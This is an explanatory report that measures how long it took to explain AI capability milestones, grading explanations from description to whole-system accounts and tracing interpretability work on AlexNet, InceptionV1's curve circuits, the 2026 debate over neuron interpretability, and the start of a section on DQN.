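# The lag between AI capability milestones and explanations of how they work

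## What counts as a milestone, an explanation and a lag

An artificial neural network is a computer program whose behaviour comes mostly from numbers that no programmer chose. Engineers write a fairly short program that defines the network and a procedure for training it on examples. Training sets the numbers, which may run to millions or billions. Such networks recognise photographs, play Go and write prose, and many reached a new level of performance years before anyone could explain how they did it. The explanation lag is the length of that delay.

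Our ignorance of how trained neural networks work is odd, because anyone with a copy of a network can print every number in it and repeat any of its calculations exactly. Lillicrap and Kording (2019) pointed out in *What does it mean to understand a neural network?* that fewer than 100 lines of code define a network that can learn to recognise objects, and that students learn to follow those lines. Yet the two researchers knew nobody, themselves included, who could say how the trained network tells a cat from a dog, or how a Go program chooses between moves. Alan Turing expected something like this in 1950, when he wrote that a learning machine's teacher would often be "very largely ignorant of quite what is going on inside" (quoted in Bau, 2024, *A History of Interpretable Machine Learning*).

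### The parts of a network

Suppose a small network reads restaurant reviews and predicts how many stars each writer gave. It consists of layers of neurons. A neuron multiplies each of its inputs by a weight, adds the products and outputs the sum, usually replacing a negative sum with zero. This output is called the neuron's activation. For example, inputs of 2 and 1 with weights of 0.5 and −0.3 give an activation of 0.7. Activations differ from one review to the next, but the weights are fixed once training ends.

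Training starts from random weights. It compares the network's prediction with the true number of stars and shifts every weight slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error. After many such shifts the predictions are good, but no one has decided what any given neuron is for.

A feature is a property of the input or task that the network represents internally, such as the fact that "good" is negated in "not good". A circuit is a set of connected parts that together carry out an identifiable computation. For example, one part might detect "not", another move that signal to the next adjective, and a third switch the adjective's contribution from positive to negative. Researchers look for features and circuits using probes, which are simple models trained to read a property from the network's activations. A probe on the third layer might separate negated words from other words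 nine times in ten. Researchers also use interventions, which change activations or weights to test whether a part matters, for instance by setting one neuron to zero and checking whether the predicted star rating changes. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), uses "feature" more narrowly, for something that also has a causal effect on behaviour, which a probe alone cannot establish.

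Single neurons often make poor units of explanation. One neuron in the review network might respond both to words for low prices and to the names of fish. A neuron like this, which responds to several seemingly unrelated things, is called polysemantic. A proposed cause is superposition, the hypothesis that networks store more features than they have neurons by overlapping them. For example, two neurons can represent three features if their activations can be negative. The two activations fix a point on a plane, and each feature has an arrow of length 1 on that plane, at 120 degrees to the other two. Projecting the point onto an arrow gives the strength of that feature. If only one feature is present, at strength 1, the projection is 1 on its own arrow and cos 120° = −0.5 on the other two, and a cut-off at zero removes the negative values. If two features are present together, each at strength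 1, their projections are 0.5 instead of 1, so the scheme works well only when features seldom occur together. Barez and colleagues note that polysemantic neurons can arise even when there are enough neurons for every feature, and researchers dispute how far the superposition hypothesis holds in image networks.

### How a network computes, and why training works

Lillicrap and Kording contrast the recipe for training a network with the trained network it produces. Engineers understand the recipe in the sense that they can write, vary and reuse it. Two things remain unexplained, and discussions of "understanding AI" often merge them. One is how a particular trained network gets its answers. The other is why the recipe works at all, that is, why adjusting weights to fit a set of examples should produce a network that also does well on new ones.

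Mechanistic interpretability tries to reverse-engineer the computation inside a trained network to explain how it gets its answers. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026) calls the mathematical study of training "learning mechanics" and observes that interpretability research has mostly described the mechanisms networks have learned, with much less on how and why those mechanisms form. The two fields can help each other, but they answer different questions. A researcher could prove that training on restaurant reviews will succeed without learning how the network handles negation, or map the negation circuit perfectly without learning why training produced it. The lag therefore has to be measured separately for each question.

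### Four grades of explanation

The field has no agreed scale for how well someone has explained a network, and the choice of standard can change the date of an explanation by years. The four grades below are this report's convention for comparing cases. The review network, an invented example, illustrates all four.

1. Description: a report of what parts of a network respond to, or what researchers can read from them, without any intervention. A probe on the third layer separates negated words from the rest.
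2. Causal evidence: changing an internal part changes the behaviour as the explanation predicts. Researchers silence a handful of third-layer neurons, and the network gives "not good" the stars it would give "good".
3. Mechanism of one behaviour: a step-by-step account of how the network produces one behaviour, which researchers have tested by intervention and on new cases. The first layer detects "not", the second copies that signal onto the next three words, and the third reverses the contribution of any adjective that carries the signal. Blocking any step causes the failure that the account predicts. The account also predicts a mistake nobody had seen: in "not by any stretch good" the adjective comes one word too late, so the network should read the phrase as praise, and it does.
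4. Whole-system account: an account that covers most of what the trained network does, including prices, sarcasm and menus in French, and how all of it adds up to a number of stars.

The lines between the lower grades match a distinction that Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) draw in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*. They borrow the computer scientist Judea Pearl's ladder of causal questions and apply it to refusal, a chatbot's habit of declining harmful requests. If activations in some layer correlate with refusal, researchers may conclude that refusal can be read from that layer. They may not conclude that the layer computes it, since an earlier layer might drive both. If changing those activations changes how often the chatbot refuses, researchers have shown an effect under the conditions they tested. They have still not shown that they found the refusal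 mechanism, or that the effect will survive new kinds of attack. (Pearl's top rung asks what would have happened on one particular prompt under a different intervention. Grade 3 is a different demand: a whole chain of steps that holds up on new inputs.)

Grade 3 is the main stopping point for the clock. It is the lowest grade that explains how a system does something, and it can be checked by testing the explanation on new cases. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) defines understanding partly in this way, as the ability to use knowledge of a network's mechanisms to predict its behaviour. Requiring grade 4 would leave nearly every clock running, perhaps permanently. Lillicrap and Kording doubted that a short account of such networks has to exist. Three rules are enough for unbeatable tic-tac-toe, but nobody knows a compact set of rules for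 Go. Engineers could not easily compress networks trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, below about 100,000 adjustable numbers.

Grade 3 also has a weakness, because it covers one behaviour and researchers naturally choose behaviours they have some hope of explaining. A grade 3 date is most informative when the behaviour helped make the system notable.

A capability milestone is the first public report of a system doing something no earlier system could do. The lag at grade $k$ is then

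$$L_k = t_k - t_0$$

where $t_0$ is the date of the milestone and $t_k$ the date of the first explanation at grade $k$. Had the review network appeared in March 2015, a probing study in September 2015 and the step-by-step account in June 2019, $L_1$ would be six months and $L_3$ four years and three months.

### Why a plausible picture is not enough

Measuring a lag only up to the first convincing illustration would make many lags look short. Saliency maps are an example of why this is risky. A saliency map colours the pixels of a photograph by how much each one matters to an image classifier's answer. The simplest kind takes the score $S$ that the network gives to a class such as "bird" and computes $\partial S/\partial x$ for each pixel $x$, which is how fast the score changes as that pixel changes. Guided Backpropagation does nearly the same calculation but discards negative values as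 it works back through the layers.

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues tested whether saliency maps depend on what the network has learned. They overwrote the weights of a trained classifier, Inception v3, with random numbers in 17 stages, starting at the output end, until no trained weights remained. The plain gradient and GradCAM maps changed substantially, but the Guided Backpropagation maps continued to show the same bird. In maps from integrated gradients, another popular method, the bird's outline stayed visible after several stages, although the pattern of positive and negative values stopped correlating with the original almost at once.

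Adebayo and colleagues also trained networks on shuffled labels, which the networks could only memorise, and Guided Backpropagation still marked most of a handwritten digit as relevant. An edge detector, an image filter that uses no network or training, produced strikingly similar pictures. The explanation comes from the viewer, who sees an outline and thinks it is a sensible thing for a classifier to use.

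The verdict on Guided Backpropagation is less settled than the experiment suggests. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) showed that the result of the randomisation test depends on the images. With specially built pictures containing several objects, only one of which determined the label, both the plain gradient and Guided Backpropagation picked out the right object and passed. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) treats passing the two randomisation tests as necessary but not sufficient for calling a method an explanation. The experiment still supports the narrower finding that people could not tell by eye whether a map had anything to do with the trained weights.

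Newer tools have the same problem. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its title from a 2009 study in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people, and found apparent brain responses using standard statistics. The paper describes a similar test on BERT, a language model, with entirely random weights. A probe could still predict the sentiment of film reviews from the activations with better than trivial accuracy, though this BERT had learned nothing. Grade 1 findings are therefore weak evidence without a comparison to an untrained network.

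Interventions can mislead too, even when people completely understand the machine being studied. In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) applied the standard methods of neuroscience to a simulation of the MOS 6502, the chip in the Apple I and the Commodore 64. They had the state of all 3,510 transistors while the chip started up three video games (Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall). Then they removed transistors one at a time, as a neuroscientist might study brain lesions. Removing any of 1,565 transistors made no difference and removing any of 1,560 stopped all three games, but some removals stopped only one game. The transistors that only Donkey Kong depended on implement simple functions, such as addition, that the game happened to need, but the usual logic would wrongly identify them as "Donkey Kong transistors".

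Other methods did little better. Some transistors' activity tracked the brightness of the last pixel on the screen, but none of those Jonas and Kording examined was directly involved in setting it. A statistical summary of all the activity correctly recovered the chip's clock signal but didn't show how the chip processes information. An engineer would instead explain that the chip fetches an instruction, decodes it, and sends numbers from its registers to an arithmetic unit, whose adders are made of logic gates, which are made of transistors. Jonas and Kording concede that a brain is not a processor, and a trained network is not one either. The lesion results still illustrate the gap between grade 2 and grade 3, because they were true causal facts about the chip, drawn from perfect data, and together they gave a false account of it.

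Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, give four criteria for an explanation. It should be "model-level", meaning that it concerns the network itself and not the prompts, tools and other software around it. It should be "ontic", meaning that it refers to things really present in the network and not to convenient fictions. It should be "causal-mechanistic", meaning that it traces a chain from input to output with no unexplained jumps. A correlation, a general law or a statement of purpose ("the heart is for pumping blood") does not meet this third criterion, and neither does a saliency map, even one that passes every randomisation test. Finally, an explanation should be falsifiable, meaning that some test could show it to be wrong.

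They also separate an explanation that gives the same outputs as the network from one whose intermediate steps match the network's own. A program that multiplies by repeated addition and one that looks answers up in a table can give identical outputs, but an account of how one works would be false of the other. Grade 3 requires matching steps, but other accounts may still fit. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* cites cases in which researchers found several incompatible explanations for the same behaviour, partly because large networks contain redundant pathways, each sufficient alone. There is also no fixed level of accuracy at which an account becomes good enough, because, as Ayonrinde and Jaburi argue, the precision people need depends on what they want the explanation for. A grade 3 date is therefore a judgement that later work can revise.

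### Dating the lag

The lag often has more than one possible start date. A system may win a contest in one month, appear in a preprint in another and reach a journal a year later. We count from the first public report and give a second date where a reasonable person might prefer it.

Researchers frequently explain a smaller, open or simplified substitute for the model that reached the milestone, often because the original is too large or its owner does not release the weights. Such work gives a firm date for when the substitute was explained, but the date for the original remains uncertain. Barez and colleagues warn that an intervention that steers one model may not transfer to another, so a lag based on a substitute should be labeled as such.

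Later tests can also refute a published explanation. If a 2014 explanation of a 2012 system is refuted and a sound one appears in 2020, the lag is eight years, though it seemed to be two until the refutation. Recent short lags deserve some suspicion because critics have had less time to test the explanations.

Some milestones have no explanation yet at the grade in question. Only a minimum lag is known for these censored cases, and leaving them out biases the average lag downward. For example, suppose one milestone from late 2022 was explained after a year and another was still unexplained in late 2026. Counting only the explained milestone gives an average lag of one year, while counting both gives at least two and a half years. Statisticians have methods for handling censored data.

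A lag also differs from what Barez and colleagues call the "interpretability gap", which they define as the disparity between what models do and what people understand about how they do it. They warn that the gap may widen as models grow. The gap is the share of a model's behaviour that is unexplained at a given moment. It has no natural unit, because there is no agreed way to count the things a model does, whereas a lag is measured in years for one milestone at one grade. The two can move in different directions. If researchers always needed two years to explain a new behaviour, and each year's models brought ten times as many new behaviours as the last, the lag would stay at two years while the number of unexplained behaviours grew tenfold annually. If new capabilities stopped arriving, the gap could close slowly over decades, and the last milestones to be explained would have the longest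 lags.

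## Image classifiers after AlexNet (2012)

The annual ImageNet contest asked entrants to sort photographs into 1,000 categories, from container ships to individual breeds of dog. An entry could make five guesses per photograph, and its top-5 error was the share of photographs for which all five guesses were wrong. In October 2012 Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton of the University of Toronto won with a neural network now known as AlexNet. Its top-5 error was 15.3%, against 26.2% for the runner-up, which relied on image features that people had designed. (The winning entry averaged several networks. A single one had an error of about 18%.)

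Bau compares AlexNet's result to an earthquake because it persuaded engineers to accept models with many layers of internal variables that nobody had designed to be interpretable. Neural networks had not always been as opaque as AlexNet, which had 60 million weights. Bau recalls that in 1986 the researchers who revived neural networks trained a tiny one to tell symmetric rows of pixels from asymmetric ones, then examined its weights and found an algorithm they could follow.

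### From pixels to a label

AlexNet is a convolutional network, which means it applies the same small filters all over an image. Each of the 96 filters in its first layer covers a patch of 11 by 11 pixels in three colours, so it has 363 weights. The network computes the filter's weighted sum for one patch, then moves the filter four pixels along and repeats this. A filter with negative weights on the left and positive ones on the right gives zero on a blank wall and a large number wherever dark meets bright, so its outputs form a map of the vertical edges in the photograph. Researchers usually call such a filter, together with its map, a unit or a neuron.

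AlexNet replaces negative outputs with zero, and after some layers it keeps only the largest value in each small neighbourhood, so that shifting the photograph by a pixel or two makes little difference. The second layer's filters run over the first layer's maps instead of the pixels, which lets them respond to combinations of edges. After five such layers come three in which every neuron takes input from all the neurons before it. The last of these gives a score $z_i$ for each of the 1,000 categories, and the network turns the scores into probabilities:

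$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

If the network gives "leopard" a score of 5 and "jaguar" a score of 3, it rates leopard $e^2 \approx 7.4$ times as probable. This describes the arithmetic completely but doesn't explain which patterns the filters in the middle layers detect. The network learned those filters from 1.2 million labelled photographs.

### What the units respond to

There was no lag for the first layer. *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton, 2012) included pictures of all 96 of its filters, which are recognisable as edges at various angles and blobs of colour. Deeper filters are harder to read because their weights apply to the outputs of other filters instead of to colours, so they can't be printed directly as colour pictures.

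In *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, Zeiler and Fergus (2013) traced the activations of deep units back to the input pixels. For a given unit, they found the nine photographs that activated it most strongly, set every other activation in its layer to zero, and passed the remaining signal back through the layers. The resulting pictures showed corners and simple combinations of edges in the second layer, textures such as mesh in the third, dog faces and birds' legs in the fourth, and whole objects in the fifth. The nine photographs for one fifth-layer unit had no obvious common subject, but the pictures showed that the unit responded to the grass in the background.

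The pictures were also useful to engineers. They showed that AlexNet's first-layer filters captured very coarse and very fine detail but little in between, and that its four-pixel steps left repeating artefacts in the second layer. Zeiler and Fergus shrank the filters to 7 by 7 pixels, halved the step and retrained. The top-5 error of a single network fell from 18.1% to 16.5%. Inspecting the network's internals succeeded here, but the result doesn't reach grade 2, because Zeiler and Fergus built a better network and did not predict what altering part of the old one would do.

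Later work cast doubt on the deconvnet pictures. Deconvnet sends signals backwards through the network in much the same way as Guided Backpropagation, the saliency method that drew the same bird after Adebayo and colleagues had randomised the network's weights. *A Theoretical Explanation for Perplexing Behaviors of Backpropagation-based Visualizations* (Nie, Zhang and Patel, 2018) gave a mathematical argument that both methods largely reconstruct the input image. A crisp dog face in a deconvnet picture may therefore owe more to the photograph than to the unit. The lists of photographs that activate each unit most strongly do not have this problem.

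Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017) replaced the viewer's eye with a score in *Network Dissection*. They assembled some 63,000 images in which people had marked the regions showing each of 1,197 concepts, such as lamps, grass or stripes. For every unit they took the regions $A$ where its activation was in its top 0.5%, and compared them with the regions $B$ that contained a given concept:

$$\text{IoU} = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}$$

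A unit counted as a detector if this ratio exceeded 0.04, which is a low threshold. If $A$ and $B$ each covered 100 pixels and shared only 10, the ratio would be 10/190, or about 0.05, and the unit would count.

Bau, Zhou and colleagues also used the score to test whether single units are worth studying. *Intriguing Properties of Neural Networks* (Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues, 2013) had reported that the photographs that most activated a random mixture of units looked as coherent as those that most activated a single unit. If so, single units would be an arbitrary thing to study. But when Bau, Zhou and colleagues mixed the units in AlexNet's fifth layer by a random rotation, which loses no information, the number of distinct concepts with a detector fell by about 80%. Individual units therefore seem to be more meaningful than random mixtures, at least in that layer.

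*Feature Visualization* (Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert, 2017) dispensed with photographs. It starts from random noise $x$ and repeatedly nudges every pixel in the direction that raises the activation $a$ of a chosen neuron:

$$x \leftarrow x + \eta\,\frac{\partial a}{\partial x}$$

Here $\eta$ is a small step size. Without extra constraints, this tends to produce fine static that activates the neuron but doesn't look like anything recognizable. The three researchers therefore shifted, rotated and rescaled the image slightly at each step, so that only patterns that still activated the neuron after these changes could build up. The method produced vivid pictures of fur, eyes, wheels and buildings from InceptionV1, also called GoogLeNet, the network with which Google won the ImageNet contest in 2014. These pictures show what causes a neuron to activate, while a collection of photographs shows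 only what tends to be present when it does. The method also depends on the extra constraints, and that dependence became important nine years later.

Systematic causal evidence about individual units came in 2018, and at first it was discouraging. In *On the Importance of Single Directions for Generalization*, Morcos, Barrett and colleagues silenced units one by one and found that those with an obvious favourite class mattered no more to overall accuracy than those without one. Zhou, Sun and colleagues then measured the effect on each class in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*. They found that silencing a single unit could badly reduce accuracy on a few particular classes, but barely changed overall accuracy because that was an average over 1,000 classes.

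### Trouble for edges, parts and objects

Three sets of experiments suggest that the standard account of image classifiers leaves out a good deal of what they use. By the mid-2010s, most introductions to the subject said that early layers find edges, middle layers assemble them into parts, and late layers assemble the parts into objects. This simple account fits the visualisations of these layers, and Barez and colleagues still summarise Zeiler and Fergus in roughly these terms, as edges first and then increasingly complex patterns.

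Szegedy and colleagues published one of them in December 2013, a month after Zeiler and Fergus. They searched for the smallest change to a photograph that would make the network assign a chosen wrong label. The changes they found were too faint for a person to notice, but they made AlexNet classify a school bus and other objects as an ostrich. Such altered inputs are called adversarial examples. Many of them also fooled networks with a different design or networks trained on different photographs, so they could not be due only to the particular weights of one network. It is hard to see how a system that recognised buses by finding wheels and windows would make this mistake.

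An influential explanation arrived in 2019, when Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues published *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*. Take a task with two classes, labelled $y = +1$ and $y = -1$. They call a feature $f$ useful if it agrees with the label on average, so that $\mathbb{E}[y f(x)] > 0$. It is robustly useful if it still agrees after the worst change $\delta$ that an attacker may make:

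$$\mathbb{E}\left[\min_{\delta}\, y f(x+\delta)\right] > 0$$

"Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features" (2019) proposed that photographs contain many features that help predict the correct label but can be disrupted by small changes to the image. People do not notice these features, but a network trained only for accuracy is likely to learn them.

*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019) tested whether the faint alterations that fool a network contain patterns that help to identify real objects. Ilyas and colleagues took small photographs from a standard collection with ten classes, altered each one imperceptibly so that a network would assign it to another class, and relabelled it with that wrong class. Dogs might now be labelled "cat" and ships "frog". They trained a new network on these images and tested it on ordinary photographs with correct labels.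 It got 63% right, where guessing would get 10%. Only the alterations matched the new labels, so they must have contained patterns that help to identify the classes. Nakkiran showed the same year, in *Adversarial Examples Are Just Bugs, Too*, that this isn't true of every adversarial example, by constructing ones that fooled a network but taught a new network nothing.

ImageNet classifiers also tended to rely more on texture than on shape. In *ImageNet-Trained CNNs Are Biased Towards Texture*, Geirhos, Rubisch and colleagues (2018) used style transfer, which repaints one picture in the texture of another, to make images in which the two cues disagree, such as a cat's outline filled with elephant skin. They showed these to people and to four ImageNet classifiers. Among answers that matched either the shape or the texture, people chose the shape 96% of the time, AlexNet 43%, InceptionV1 31%,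 and ResNet-50, a more accurate network from 2015, 22%. When they retrained ResNet-50 on photographs repainted in random styles, which made texture useless as a clue, its figure rose to 81%. The preference therefore comes largely from the training images and is not built into convolution. Hermann, Chen and Kornblith (2020) added in *The Origins and Prevalence of Texture Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks* that a probe could still recover shape from the networks' later layers, so the classifiers had the information but gave it little weight.

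In *Approximating CNNs with Bag-of-Local-Features Models Works Surprisingly Well on ImageNet*, Brendel and Bethge (2019) tested how well a network could classify images from texture alone. Their network processed patches of 17 by 17 pixels separately and added up the evidence for each category, without using the patches' positions in the photograph. It matched AlexNet's accuracy. A network could therefore have reached the 2012 milestone without assembling parts into objects, although this doesn't prove that AlexNet worked that way. The most widely repeated grade 1 account of the milestone was at best incomplete, and the evidence against it took six years to accumulate.

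### The curve circuit

In March 2020, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, most of them at OpenAI, proposed in *Zoom In* that researchers trace small pieces of a network weight by weight instead of arguing about whole networks. *Zoom In* claimed that networks consist of understandable features, that the weights between features form understandable circuits, and that similar features and circuits recur in different networks. Its main example was neurons that detect curves. The group found these neurons in AlexNet and several later classifiers, but traced the circuit in InceptionV1.

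Layer 3b of InceptionV1 has ten of these curve detectors, each responding most strongly to arcs at a particular angle, and together they cover the full circle. In *Curve Detectors* (2020), Cammarata, Goh and colleagues checked this with photographs, feature visualisation, and thousands of artificial arcs whose angle and curvature they could vary. The artificial arcs are the most informative test because they contain no fur, wheels or scenery that might be causing the response instead.

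*Curve Circuits* (January 2021) explained how the network builds the detectors. The first layer finds edges at different angles, and the next two combine them into more dependable line detectors. Layer 3a assembles lines into rough curve detectors, and layer 3b combines these, along with more lines, into good ones. At each stage the weights follow roughly the same rule. Let $\tau(p)$ be the direction in which the ideal curve runs at position $p$, and $\phi$ the direction that a line detector in the previous layer prefers. Then, in simplified form,

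$$w(p,\phi) \approx g\big(\phi - \tau(p)\big)$$

where $g$ is positive when the two directions agree and negative when they clash. A detector for an arch, ∩, takes positive evidence from a rising line at its left end, a flat line at the top and a falling line at its right end. A cup, ∪, has a falling line on the left and a rising one on the right, so both ends count against it and the detector stays quiet. Rotating all the weights by 45 degrees gives, approximately, the weights of the detector for an arch tilted by 45 degrees. Ten neurons thus share one algorithm.

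The researchers then built the circuit themselves, using a short program that set the weights of every layer according to these rules, with no training and no photographs. The hand-made neurons responded to arcs at different angles much as the trained ones did. Removing the trained curve detectors from InceptionV1 lowered its accuracy on ImageNet, and putting the hand-made ones in their place restored more than half of the loss. Wrong rules would have restored very little, though the trained neurons evidently carry something that these rules leave out.

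This work reaches grade 3, with the reservation that AlexNet and InceptionV1 were admired for classifying images, not for detecting curves. *Zoom In* came closer to explaining classification by tracing how a neuron detects cars from windows above and wheels below, but it fell well short of explaining how the network chooses a label. In the next layer, the network appeared to spread the car feature across several neurons that mainly detect dogs.

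### The car among the dogs

InceptionV1 formed a clean car detector, then seemed to spread its signal over neurons that mostly responded to dogs. Olah, Cammarata and colleagues took this as a sign of superposition, since cars and dogs rarely appear together and could share neurons with little loss. They also described neuron 55 in layer 4e, which responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. The two cases became standard evidence that networks represent unrelated things with the same neurons, and helped justify years of work on separating them.

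In October 2026 Cammarata withdrew this interpretation in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, arguing that he and Olah had misread the car-and-dog circuit when they found it in 2019. They had assumed that the network was storing the car in a combination of dog neurons for later neurons to read back out, but he now reports that nothing reads that combination. It was also the only circuit of its kind that they published and the only one he ever saw, and he knows of none from anyone else. Cammarata wrote the essay at the interpretability company Goodfire and describes it as informal and as a "working hypothesis".

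The Chinese technology journalist 高 (2026) describes the new reading in detail in *推翻一切！Nick Cammarata 万字长文宣告，AI 不是黑箱，99% 神经元清晰可见*. Cammarata's team traced signals through the circuit and cut connections, and concluded that the "dog" neurons detect things that face the camera and are symmetrical from left to right, including the fronts of cars. On this account, neuron 55 detects V shapes. Pointed fox faces, flames and the jets of a fireboat excite it, and round things suppress it. The old visualisations were misleading because ImageNet is full of cats and dogs, so an image optimised to excite the neuron tended to pick up whiskers and fur. In its newer method, the team keeps the optimisation close to the activations that real photographs produce, and also examines what suppresses a neuron.

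That correction is plausible and fits what Adebayo and colleagues found about trusting pictures. But "V shape" is vague, and someone determined to find one theme in a fox, a fire and a car could probably find several. The description is useful only if it predicts the neuron's response to new images, as the curve account did with artificial arcs.

Cammarata makes a larger claim about InceptionV1's last layer, where the early researchers found almost no interpretable neurons. He blames architectural problems that made the later layers overflow, compounded by weak tools. Engineers have since changed network designs to help deep layers learn. When he applies such changes and keeps the size and training data the same, he finds 99 to 100% of the neurons in that layer easy to interpret. He also trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes, and all were broadly legible. A small version might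 have one neuron for all cars where a large version has separate neurons for many kinds of car. Under superposition, the small version's neuron should instead have responded to both cars and something unrelated.

Cammarata tested a more severe restriction by cutting layer 3b from 480 neurons to 10 and retraining the network from scratch. All ten were interpretable, including one that merged the separate curve detectors into a single detector of curves and rings. The result is striking, but layer 3b may be an easy place to get it. Superposition works well only for features that seldom occur together, and nearly every photograph contains both lines and curves. The hypothesis predicts superposition most strongly for rare features, such as particular objects, and the evidence on those comes from the later layers and the 300-fold comparison.

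Cammarata proposes "recursive generalization" as an alternative to superposition. In his account, a neuron starts by detecting one thing and extends to related things during training. His example from a language model is a neuron that detected "iy", then "diy", then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only the first and last would think the neuron mixed unrelated things. When he retrained the original InceptionV1 and followed the neurons that were hardest to interpret, he saw them extend to related features in the same way.

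### Does it hold for language models?

The essay attracted attention mainly because Cammarata extends the claim to language models. He notes that as late as 2023, about 1.7% of a language model's neurons counted as interpretable by the most generous measure in a project he had started at OpenAI. His team has now done preliminary audits of Alibaba's open model Qwen3-32B, treating each neuron's positive and negative activations as separate "poles". Roughly 90% of the poles have one main job, often with small related offshoots, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2 to 4% remain unexplained. Cammarata warns that these percentages depend on the threshold for weak activations and on what counts as a single job. He reports similar results for models with trillions of parameters.

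Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, was among those who praised the essay, according to *Explosive Document Claims That AI Is Not What We Think* (Landymore, 2026). Specialists cited in a news summary, *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026), were less enthusiastic. Chris Potts of Stanford considered it little more than a hunch. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind found it interesting but didn't think it changed the overall picture much. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that less than 0.01% of a leading model's internals are understood. Hilton's figure and Cammarata's 90% are less contradictory than they look, because nearly every neuron can have a label while almost nobody knows how the neurons work together. Cammarata leaves open how much combinations of neurons matter.

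*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, November 2026), a companion paper that Cammarata co-wrote, gave firmer numbers for another Qwen model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. This mixture-of-experts model sends each token, or piece of text, to only a few of its many blocks of neurons. When the researchers silenced the weakest 92.2% of activations in the selected blocks, the model's loss, a measure of its prediction error, rose by only 2.9%. Most neurons had a single role, or one that greatly outweighed the rest. The researchers also had AI agents write a short description of each neuron. Using these descriptions, a second model could tell with 95% accuracy which passages made a neuron fire and which were random text. "V shape" needs this kind of test, although random text is an undemanding comparison. Tigges and colleagues concede that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic.

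In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, the pseudonymous critic inneratom-ai (2026) repeated the silencing test on 23 open models, allowing the same 2.9% rise in loss and counting the neurons that each model still needed per token. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, which favours Goodfire. But the largest model has 36 times as many neurons, so the number needed rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000. Anyone tracing a single prediction from start to finish has to deal with all of those neurons, however small their share of the total. The critic also points out that Tigges and colleagues left one always-active block untouched, and that counting it raises the share they kept from 7.8% to about 18%. The 90% figure itself has not yet been tested.

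Other work supports part of Cammarata's case. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, looked at what neurons contribute to a model's output instead of what activates them. A neuron added two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. One neuron in a Llama model promotes the word "John" both for the password-cracking program John the Ripper and for the Gospel writer. The texts that activate it look unrelated, but its effect is the same each time. Linsefors (2026), in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, gives theoretical reasons to expect something similar. She thinks superposition in the neurons would create too much interference, but she expects it in the residual stream, the shared channel through which a language model's layers pass information to each other.

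The researchers' choice of texts also matters. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) asks whether the neuron descriptions would hold for gibberish, malicious prompts and patterns that a model must learn from the input itself. Safety researchers care most about such inputs, and a description that fits ordinary prose may fail on them.

### The lag at each grade

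The clock for AlexNet starts in October 2012.

| Grade | Explanation | Date | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, description | Zeiler and Fergus, all layers | November 2013 | 1 year 1 month |
| 2, causal evidence | Zhou, Sun and colleagues, silencing units | June 2018 | 5 years 8 months |
| 3, mechanism of one behaviour | *Curve Circuits* | January 2021 | 8 years 3 months |
| 4, whole-system account | none | | more than 14 years |

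The grade 3 entry is the most open to dispute. It relies on a substitute for AlexNet, because Olah, Cammarata and their colleagues did most of their circuit work on InceptionV1, which appeared in September 2014. The lag from that date is 6 years 4 months. The behaviour explained is also minor. A stricter reader could ask for a tested, step-by-step account of something that made AlexNet famous, such as how it tells a leopard from a jaguar. By that standard, the case is still censored at more than 14 years.

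The nearest candidate for grade 4 is Cammarata's modified InceptionV1, which he calls "the first non-trivial neural network I feel I mostly understand". This is one researcher's impression, and nobody has yet tested his understanding of the whole network. Even if it holds up, it will explain a descendant of the system Google entered in the 2014 ImageNet competition, and AlexNet's 60 million weights will remain largely unexplained.

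## DQN and game-playing agents trained by reward (2013)

In December 2013, fourteen months after AlexNet won the ImageNet contest, the London company DeepMind reported a neural network that had learned to play Atari video games from the screen's pixels. Like AlexNet, it had convolutional layers, but it learned from only the game's score, without examples of the right answers. Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues (2013) called it a deep Q-network, or DQN, in *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning*.

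In 2013, nobody could explain how a trained DQN picked its moves or why the training worked, and existing theory gave reasons to expect that the training might fail. Researchers have since made more progress on explaining why the training works than on explaining how a trained DQN picks its moves.

### Learning from the score

Reinforcement learning trains an agent by reward. The agent, here the program that plays the game, observes a state $s$, takes an action $a$, receives a reward $r$ and arrives in a new state $s'$. Learning is difficult because rewards come late. In Breakout, the player bounces a ball off a paddle to knock bricks out of a wall, and earns points for a good paddle movement only when the ball reaches the bricks.

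Q-learning, which Christopher Watkins introduced in 1989, handles the delay by estimating a number $Q(s,a)$ for every state and action. It stands for the total reward the agent can expect if it takes action $a$ now and plays as well as possible afterwards. Later rewards count for less, because each step of delay multiplies them by a discount $\gamma$ slightly below 1. After every step the agent corrects its estimate:

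$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow Q(s,a) + \alpha\left[r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a') - Q(s,a)\right]$$

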